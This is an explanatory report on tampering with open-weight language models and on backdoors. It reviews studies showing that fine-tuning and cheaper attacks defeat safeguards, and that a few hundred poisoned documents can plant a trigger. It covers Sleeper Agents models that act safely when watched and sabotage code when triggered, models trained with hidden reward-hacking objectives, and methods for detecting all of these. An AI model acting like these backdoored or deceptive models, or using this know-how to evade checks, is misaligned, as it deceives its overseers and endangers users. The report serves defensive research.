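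Even in biology, the evidence comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version got half of the standard WMDP biology questions right, and none could compete with other open models of the same size. A larger model might infer missing facts from harmless text. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why. They also cite work in which filtering out a narrow scientific topic, rather than a whole field, gave no lasting protection.

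### The re-evaluations of 2026

Several teams retested these defences in 2026, mostly with attacks that the defences' developers had not tried. The simplest was to fine-tune the model for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. An attacker can exceed that limit once the model is released.

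They then applied six of the surveyed defences (TAR and SEAM were not among them) to four models and ran the same attack for three passes through its training data. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, with harmfulness rising by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the harshest setting, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version finished at 0.528.

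Defences designed to make the model collapse did not always do so. One of them, CTRAP, let a model's harmfulness rise from 0.03 to 0.52 while its general score fell only from 57% to 50%. The best result came from a defence called VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. Before the attack, that model's general score was 43% with the defence and 66% without it. Each run used a single random ordering of the data, so individual results may be partly luck, but luck does not explain why harmfulness rose in all 72 cases.

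*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and SEAM against changes that require no further training and much less compute than fine-tuning. It reports that these changes raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The table shows results for one such change to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
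|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM had almost no effect on two of the three sets, and TAR held up noticeably better. One TAR result started at 29%, so not every case was below 10%. The paper also reports a second, much higher figure of 77% for TAR on HarmBench, so the size of TAR's advantage is uncertain.

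The figures reflect a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the change produced a harmful reply. A single altered model would usually answer fewer harmful requests, although ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. The team also trained both defences itself and used TAR's original data for both, which may have put SEAM at a disadvantage. It tested the version of TAR that protects refusals, which Tamirisa and colleagues had never found to be very strong. The results don't show how the version that suppresses weapons knowledge would have fared.

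The models that proved brittle in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* included a small one protected by SEAM, a self-destructive safeguard, and another that had gone through safety-focused pretraining. SEAM may still work as described against fine-tuning, which its developers tested. But Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which suppresses refusal failures without removing the underlying knowledge will remain vulnerable to methods that need fewer resources, and that evaluators should routinely try those methods. Adding one such method to the training of TAR and SEAM reduced that method's success by 10% to 20%.

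### What a claim of tamper resistance should state

Qi and colleagues compare the problem to burglary ratings for safes. A safe with the American rating TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe, but a buyer knows what the rating covers. Claims about a model's safeguards should be just as specific.

An evaluation of a safeguard should start with the attacker's budget. Researchers usually count fine-tuning steps, which are easy to compare but are a poor measure of difficulty because running more of them costs little. Money, computing time, expertise and access to suitable data matter more. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, adds that AI models can increasingly do the engineering for the attacker, so a barrier that depends on skill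 may not last. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harm repeatedly during an attack, in both the defended model and an undefended one, to show whether the defence stops the attack or only delays it.

A defence that works against a weak attack can fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence, Booster, against a deliberately weakened attack, and it cut a Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 with every version of the defences they had tuned this way. Booster could be worth using against careless or half-hearted attackers, as long as nobody advertises it as protection against serious ones.

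A claim that a safeguard survives tampering should also list the kinds of change the testers tried, including changes to prompts, the model's internal activity and its weights. Testing a defence only against fine-tuning does not show that it resists other kinds of change.

Readers need to know how capable the model is after the defence is added but before any attack, to see what honest users lose, and again after the attack, to see whether the attacker got anything useful. Hossain and colleagues found that extreme fine-tuning could make Qwen3-8B look very harmful while its general score fell from 59% to 18%, so they counted only attacks that lowered the model's general score by no more than a tenth.

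Finally, people with no stake in the defence should have tried to break it. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the most any defence withstood in outside testing was several hundred. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering evaluation, and they consider it unclear whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder tampering.

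*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to this standard than most work on the subject. It states the length and content of its attacks, includes several other kinds of tampering, measures what the models lost, and describes the attack that defeated every version. The team also released the models so that others could try attacking them.

### Defences that do not depend on the weights

A developer can avoid the problem by controlling who gets the weights and when. In a staged release, the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses, and can then strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release before publishing the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was a short version of this.

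With vetted access, the developer keeps the weights and serves the most capable version only to customers it has checked, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. This works better than filtering in cybersecurity, where attack and defence overlap, because the developer can vet customers instead of removing the skill. In biology, vetted access also works well alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted scientist is using it. This would take advantage of the model's ability to use supplied information, which is a weakness in an open model.

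Unlike defences in the weights, these controls depend on the company's judgement about whom to trust, and they can shut out independent researchers and small security teams with good reasons to use the model. They also stop working if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

Withholding a model entirely offers the strongest protection against downloads, but it also does the most harm to people who would have used the model well. It does not stop a rival from releasing a similar model a few months later. For a model that could help with biological weapons, a developer can both withhold the model and filter the most dangerous material out of its training data. A thief who copied the model would then still have to find that material elsewhere.

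## How a backdoor could enter a model, and what experiments have shown

Tamper-resistant safeguards protect the public from people who hold a model's weights, whereas a backdoor threatens the holder. Anyone who influenced the weights or the accompanying files before the download could have planted the backdoor, possibly including people with no connection to the developer.

### Points of entry

| Point of entry | Who would have access | Who might notice |
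|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Anyone who can publish or edit web pages or code | The developer, if its filters or audits catch the material |
| The developer's own training | The company, its staff, contractors who supply examples, or an intruder | Colleagues and internal security staff, but hardly anyone outside |
| Later fine-tuning by a third party | Whoever adapts, merges or compresses the model and republishes it | A recipient who tests the new version against the original |
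| Files packaged with the weights | Whoever uploads or repackages the download | Hosting sites and users who run security scanners |

Much of a model's pretraining data comes from the public web, so an outsider can try to poison it without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), who want the US government to invest in defences, explain in *AI Integrity* that such an attacker has little control over the outcome, because the developer's filters may remove the text or the model may learn something other than what the attacker intended. They report one real case, from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator gave users a way around the refusals of DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code repositories. Their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote. If it is accurate, an outsider put this backdoor in DeepSeek's model, so a backdoor in a Chinese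 model is not necessarily its developer's work.

Post-training mostly uses private data, so an attacker needs access to the company or to a contractor that supplies it with examples. The company itself could plant a backdoor most easily. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that the original developer controls the training, the testing and the records of both. A lone employee would have to get past colleagues, but they may not be enough of a safeguard. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about executives, who can often override security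 controls and influence internal reviews. That concern applies equally to American and Chinese companies.

After release, anyone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model can add a backdoor to the new version, so the base model's name is a poor guide to who might have tampered with that version. For example, a version of Qwen or Llama could contain a backdoor added by a firm from a different country than the original developer's. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that someone could also add a backdoor by accident, by training on data that another person had poisoned. A recipient who wants an exact copy of the original can check its digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. This doesn't help with a derivative, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

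Researchers have found far more real cases of tampering in the packaged files than in the weights. Matsuoka cites a report by the software company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, one of which gave an outsider control of the user's computer when loaded. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026), a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, cites a much larger count by the security firm Protect AI, which had flagged more than 352,000 files as suspicious in 51,700 of the site's models by April 2025. Both firms sell security products, and a suspicious file may turn out to be harmless. Fedasiuk uses the count to argue that poisoning is already an established problem in open models, but it doesn't measure backdoors in weights.

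Scanners may also miss packaged files that contain instructions to the model instead of program code. In July 2025 the firm Pillar Security disclosed a weakness affecting 1.5 million model files. It would let an attacker add instructions that most users and security tools would not see. According to Fedasiuk, Hugging Face declined to classify the weakness as a security issue.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

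In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove backdoors that the team had planted in models. Matsuoka describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt indicated one year and code with exploitable flaws when it indicated the next. Other models answered normally until the input contained a sign that they were in public use, and then gave the same hostile reply to every question.

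Anthropic calls the models "intentionally-created proxies" for a model that behaves well while its developer is watching and badly afterwards. Nobody had found such behaviour in a released model, and the experiment does not estimate how common it might be.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward the models' own answers when they were helpful and harmless, and used adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to stop. None reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, in which case their code could contain up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

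Ordinary safety training may fail to remove a backdoor because the model already gives good answers whenever the trigger is absent, which leaves little to correct. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how some models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. They stopped misbehaving when testers used inputs that only resembled the trigger, so they looked safe even though the real trigger still worked.

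Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors after training, which is worrying because today's leading models are probably larger still. But later attempts to repeat the experiment with Llama models gave mixed results. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted it, and some patterns were the opposite of those in the original paper.

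Anthropic published a more encouraging follow-up in April 2024. Its researchers built a simple classifier without using the trigger, and it identified almost perfectly, from the models' internal activity, which prompts would set off the bad behaviour. They warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they had inserted the backdoors.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training, as a developer would. An outsider who poisons public data can add only a small amount of text to billions of harmless documents. Earlier studies assumed that this attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, and a larger dataset would require proportionally more.

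Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish when the trigger appeared, was harmless.

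With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size. With 100 it did not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Poisoned text made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the effect of the poisoning. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the extra clean data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate comparison of 24 models in which larger models also learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

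In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the backdoor worked. This backdoor is closer to what an attacker might want than one that makes a model write gibberish, but it is harder for an outsider to tamper with fine-tuning data than with web pages.

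Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training. A more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging software in certain settings, might take more examples. The study tested no model above 13 billion weights, and leading models are much larger, although Banerjee and Aarne read it as suggesting that a few documents could poison a model of any size. The result is a concern for Anthropic as well as for its open-weight competitors, because its closed models also learn from public text.

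### Whether backdoors survive further training

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a backdoor, just as it can weaken a model's refusals. When Souly and colleagues planted a different harmless behaviour, switching from English to German, and then continued training on clean text, the backdoor slowly faded. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning cut the success rate of a planted behaviour from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three coding models, and that most of what remained survived later reinforcement learning. But Matsuoka describes an earlier experiment on AI agents in which clean fine-tuning generally left the success rate above 90%.

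The results vary widely because the experiments used different behaviours, models and amounts of further training. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may well weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it can't assume the backdoor is gone. Even a low success rate could matter if an agent is exposed to the trigger repeatedly. If the trigger produces the behaviour 7% of the time and each exposure is independent, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in 20 exposures is about 77% (1 − 0.93²⁰).

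### Whether backdoors pass through distillation

A company might hope to get rid of a backdoor by training a new model on the old one's answers. Whether this works depends largely on whether the trigger appears in the new model's training examples. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that simple backdoors based on a rare string of characters generally don't pass to the new model if the trigger is absent. The paper's own experiments test what happens when it is present.

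The teacher models in these experiments refused ordinary requests that contained the trigger. Sumit and colleagues trained each student model on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger, and also tested it with similar strings that should have had no effect. The outcome depended on the model family and on how the trigger appeared in the prompts.

In one arrangement, a Qwen teacher's backdoor did not pass to its student. The teacher refused 96% of the time when given the trigger, but the student refused only 16% of the time, no more often than for the wrong strings. Under the same conditions, a Gemma student inherited a less precise backdoor. It still reacted to the trigger 79% of the time, but it also reacted to 26% of wrong strings, compared with 14% for its teacher. In a second arrangement, the Qwen student's backdoor was more precise than its teacher's. The teacher reacted to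 nearly every wrong string, while the student reacted to 95% of triggers and only 44% of wrong strings.

In the second arrangement, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples when people, rather than the teacher, had written the rest of the answers. A company that checks only the teacher could therefore miss a backdoor that enters through the prompts it collected for distillation.

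### Hidden traits in unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait from examples that seem unrelated to it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. It occurred when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. The researchers explained that models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways, so a student that adjusts its weights to imitate the teacher's numbers also becomes more like the teacher in other respects.

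In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can pass from a teacher model to a student in this way. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The student trained only on number sequences, with no names or French. It then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names. The rate was still 20.2% for women's names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

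This student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. The backdoor also transferred through text alone, in a different set-up that used 50 times as many number sequences. In both cases, the teacher and student shared a base model.

Other researchers have found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

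Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) partly disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They report transfer in a small model even when they retrained all of its weights, and rare, weak transfer between unrelated models. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every comparison student did. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of runs met this test, and in half of those the probability of naming the animal rose by at least 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, 14% of runs met it, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

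*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a test on larger models in which OLMo and Qwen models were trained on each other's number sequences. Preferences for three animals did not transfer in either direction. But ordinary prose can convey more than numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences did pass between model families through filtered prose.

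On this evidence, subliminal learning is most likely when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of a closely related model, such as another derivative of the same Qwen model. Fine-tuning a model from an unrelated family makes transfer less likely but does not rule it out. Filtering the text for suspicious content would not help much, because the numbers in these experiments contained nothing a reader would recognise as suspicious.

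### From the laboratory to released models

These experiments show that people with the right access can plant backdoors, and that some backdoors survive further training or pass to another model. The researchers created every backdoor they studied, so the experiments provide no evidence that any developer has planted one. Matsuoka warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as evidence that a particular released model is malicious, and he does not count a developer's nationality as evidence either.

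Fedasiuk makes a stronger case for concern about China. He points out that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The state could use this law to demand a backdoor, but the law isn't evidence that it has, and Fedasiuk cites no case of a developer planting one in a model's weights.

### A developer's motives and deterrents

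The clearest motive for planting a backdoor is to compromise software written with coding assistants. An intelligence agency that wants access to many organisations normally has to find a way into each one. If those organisations all used the same compromised model to write software, the model could introduce flaws for the agency to exploit later. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional example of such an attack. They consider states the most likely attackers and expect less interest from ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily through ransomware or data theft.

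The risk of discovery should deter a developer that publishes its weights more than one that keeps them private. A company can quietly replace a compromised closed model, but once it publishes a model's weights, rivals, security researchers and foreign governments have copies they can examine for years, with better tools than existed at release. If a backdoor were discovered, the developer could lose customers around the world, and buyers might well abandon other developers from the same country. A government behind the backdoor would risk diplomatic damage and retaliation, and an employee who planted one could face prosecution for espionage.

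A developer might hope to deny responsibility for a backdoor, since flawed code can look like an honest mistake and poisoned text on the web could have come from anyone. Deniability would make the developer harder to punish in court or through sanctions, but it would do less to keep customers, who can switch to another model on suspicion alone. An outsider who poisons public data anonymously has less to lose than the developer or its staff.

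Unreliable triggers are another deterrent to planting a backdoor. Once a model is public, the developer can't control who fine-tunes it, what instructions they give it or what software they connect it to. The backdoor has to survive those changes, and the trigger has to reach the model. A trigger that is too common could expose the backdoor by activating it for people the developer did not mean to target.

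Stealing information also requires more than a working backdoor. Matsuoka lists five conditions: the model must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the model must have the authority to act, the information must have a way out, and someone must be able to receive it. A backdoored model on a computer with no outside connection cannot send data to its developer. Sabotage through flawed code does not need such a connection, because people may later install the finished program on other machines.

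Spies usually have easier methods than a backdoor. A company that runs a model as an online service receives its customers' questions and files, so it needs no backdoor to read or keep them. Fedasiuk notes that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, including earlier parts of the conversation. A spy targeting an organisation that runs its own copy of a model could use ordinary hacking, or plant malicious instructions in an email or web page that a model with no backdoor will read.

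A backdoor for collecting information would therefore be most useful against targets that keep their models on their own machines and are hard to reach in other ways. For sabotage in a war, however, a government might need the backdoor to work only once, and could decide that this single use was worth more than the developer's foreign business.

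## Searching for a backdoor in a model someone else trained

An organisation that downloads a model can examine it directly, even if it can't determine the developer's motives. It has the weights, can send as many prompts as it likes, and can record the internal activity each one produces.

### Why weights are harder to read than source code

To hide a backdoor in ordinary software, a programmer has to write it into the code, perhaps as an instruction to let in anyone who types a certain password. A reviewer may overlook that instruction, but anyone who finds it can work out what it does. A model's weights contain no such instruction, because each behaviour comes from many numbers together, and the same numbers also contribute to other behaviours.

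*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* shows that a backdoor can share components with a model's ordinary functions. It studied models with 1 billion to 24 billion weights that had learned in pretraining to switch languages when they met a trigger. The researchers examined attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. They identified the heads that processed the trigger and the heads that helped set the language of ordinary replies. Of all the heads in either group, 18% to 43% belonged to both. An inspector therefore can't count on finding a separate part that serves only the backdoor.

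### The arithmetic of testing

The most obvious check is to use the model and see whether it misbehaves. Suppose it does so on a fraction *p* of prompts, independently each time. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* trials is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 prompts, a tester needs about 300,000 trials for a 95% chance of catching it. A model that misbehaves on 0.3% of prompts has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 trials without misbehaving, so 1,000 clean trials rule out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, *n* clean trials rule out rates above 3/*n* at that confidence level.

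This reasoning assumes that every prompt is equally likely to set off the behaviour. A backdoor with a secret trigger may work every time the trigger appears and never otherwise, so how often it shows up in ordinary testing depends on how often ordinary prompts contain the trigger, which is almost never if the trigger is an odd string of characters. A tester could run 300,000 trials without seeing the behaviour, correctly conclude that the model rarely misbehaves on ordinary prompts, and still know almost nothing about whether it has a backdoor.

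A tester has practically no chance of guessing a trigger that is an arbitrary string. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens can form about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences. Trying a million of these every second would take about a billion years. A tester is more likely to find a trigger that is a topic or a type of task, because they may think to try it.

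Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, searched for backdoors by feeding each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, up to ten times, so that the text drifted towards what the model had seen in fine-tuning. They tested six backdoored models with 20 everyday opening prompts, such as a request for a coffee recipe. Repeating the same prompt exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Feeding the answers back exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120, covering five of the six models, and gave two false alarms.

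If every opening prompt had the same 19% chance of success on every model, 20 prompts would expose a model's backdoor almost 99% of the time. No prompt exposed the sixth model's backdoor, which suggests that the chance varies a lot between models. These backdoors also produced openly malicious text, which is much easier for a tester to recognise than a subtle flaw in a computer program.

An inspector who fears a particular behaviour can test possible triggers one by one. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one test, they added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts, which required roughly 3.6 million answers per search, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations. But the researchers had put the trigger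 among the candidates, and a real inspector can't be sure that the list includes it. Testing every pair of tokens from the same pool would mean testing about 576 million candidates.

Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to bring out the behaviour found general jailbreaks but never recovered the trigger. In one model, 97% of the random candidates also produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. As Hughes and colleagues point out, a successful search shows that a user can elicit the behaviour, but not that anyone planted a trigger for it.

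### Comparing answers to matched prompts

Another test uses pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail, such as the date, the customer's name or the country where a program will run. It can reveal differences too small to notice in any one answer. Suppose a model writes flawed code for 20% of ordinary tasks but 30% of tasks that mention a certain client. Each flaw could look accidental, but with about 290 tasks of each kind, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

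The inspector has to guess which prompt detail might trigger a backdoor, and testing many details produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, about five of every 100 details that have no effect will appear to have one, so the inspector needs to retest any apparent effect with new prompts. An effect that recurs may still be a learned bias rather than a backdoor.

What a backdoor test reveals also depends on which prompts the tester compares. Researchers at Microsoft repeated the *Sleeper Agents* experiment in which the year given in the prompt determined whether a model wrote safe or vulnerable code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports that these models also wrote vulnerable code for 41% to 70% of tasks that mentioned no year. A tester who compared only the two years would have missed how much the training had changed the models' behavior on ordinary tasks.

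### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* presents a scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, that searches for a trigger without knowing what it is or what it does. The scanner relies on several signs that the researchers found in backdoored models:

- The models memorised the poisoned examples used to plant the backdoor more strongly than harmless ones, and would recite them, trigger included, when given almost no prompt.
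- When a prompt contained the trigger, the models processed it almost separately from the rest of the text, which showed up as a distinctive pattern of attention.
- The trigger made the models' answers more predictable and very different from their usual ones.
- Part of a trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from it worked about half the time.

The scanner first collects several hundred samples of text that the model produces with almost no prompting and picks out recurring fragments. It scores each fragment by how closely the model's reaction fits the signs above, then tries the ten highest-scoring fragments on test prompts. It flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough. For vulnerable code, the threshold was twice the usual rate of such code.

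The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had planted the backdoors in 45 of these and downloaded the other two.

| Planted behaviour | Base model | Models tested | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hostile reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed hostile reply | DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
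| Fixed hostile reply | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed hostile reply | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Vulnerable code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Vulnerable code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed reply and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code, or 87% overall. For one of those five, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the original. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

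These are good results for a tool that starts with so little information, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. All 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and the same reply, so the researchers in effect tested two backdoors repeatedly. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

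A scanner's false-alarm rate matters a great deal to a site that hosts many models. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 87% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 87 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. Someone would have to examine each flagged model further.

In most of its misses, the scanner either failed to pick the trigger out of the recited text or didn't include it in the final ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and has more difficulty when the output varies, as with insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* adds that its tests focused on fixed triggers, not ones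 that vary or depend on context. The scanner needs the weights, so customers of a closed service can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

Published scores for such scanners may not carry over to other models. Hasan and Hossain report that an earlier scanner, BAIT, averaged 0.98 across 153 models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Microsoft's researchers tried BAIT on three of their own model families, it caught 43%, 77% and 92% of the backdoored models. The two measures differ, and Microsoft was comparing BAIT with its own product. Microsoft's method has had a similar problem. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

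### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

Haselhorst and colleagues at the University of Bonn instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal activity but not the activity the backdoor causes. The researchers then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for topics on which their internal activity differs.

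One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter produced the largest difference, although none of its prompts expressed that obsession. An inspector who knew nothing about the backdoor would have had a strong hint about where to look. In all eight backdoored models the team tested, prompts with the real trigger also stood out clearly from harmless ones.

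The method helps much less with an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompts resemble it. All the models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights. The researchers also wrote a few of the 518 groups to lie close to a trigger, which made the test easier than searching a general collection of prompts.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared suspect models with the exact models they were fine-tuned from. They planted five kinds of backdoor in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights and tested methods of comparing weights, internal activity and output. Each method produces ranked lists of words that may hint at what the fine-tuning taught. The best method, which compares weights, put a word naming the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. Every method failed on some backdoor or on a version the team had made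 harder to find.

The team also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also turned up in the controls, so the methods had picked up the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. Comparing only with the original model would not have exposed this mistake. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the methods by checking for a word they already knew, and they describe this score as a yardstick, not a detector. A real inspector would have to read the lists and judge which words looked suspicious.

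Comparing a model with the original works best when the suspected attacker modified it after its release. A company that buys a customised Qwen from a supplier can compare it with Alibaba's own version. If the company distrusts Alibaba, it has no earlier version of Qwen that it knows is clean. The Bonn method can start from an unrelated model instead, but models from different developers differ in many ways unrelated to backdoors, especially in which requests they refuse.

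### Watching for the moment a backdoor activates

Anthropic built a probe for its *Sleeper Agents* models, a classifier that recognised from their internal activity when they were about to misbehave. Matsuoka observes that detecting when a model turns bad is a different problem from finding its trigger. A probe can raise an alarm if the trigger arrives while the model is in use, but it can't show beforehand that the model has no backdoor, because there is no suspicious activity to detect until someone supplies the trigger.

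Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models that switched languages in response to a trigger. Some features of the models' internal activity distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not always control the response. Suppressing other features elsewhere in the model could stop the language switch.

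Other researchers have tried to find the trigger for a known bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that have a meaning, such as the belief that a certain year has arrived. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger.

### Auditing exercises

Some researchers test whole investigations instead of single tools. In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal or habit, and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one of the first, in which researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective. The teams tried to provoke the behaviour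 and studied the model's internal activity, among other methods.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), many of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, built a larger sample of 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated the models. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and more capable ones have since been released. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

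| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

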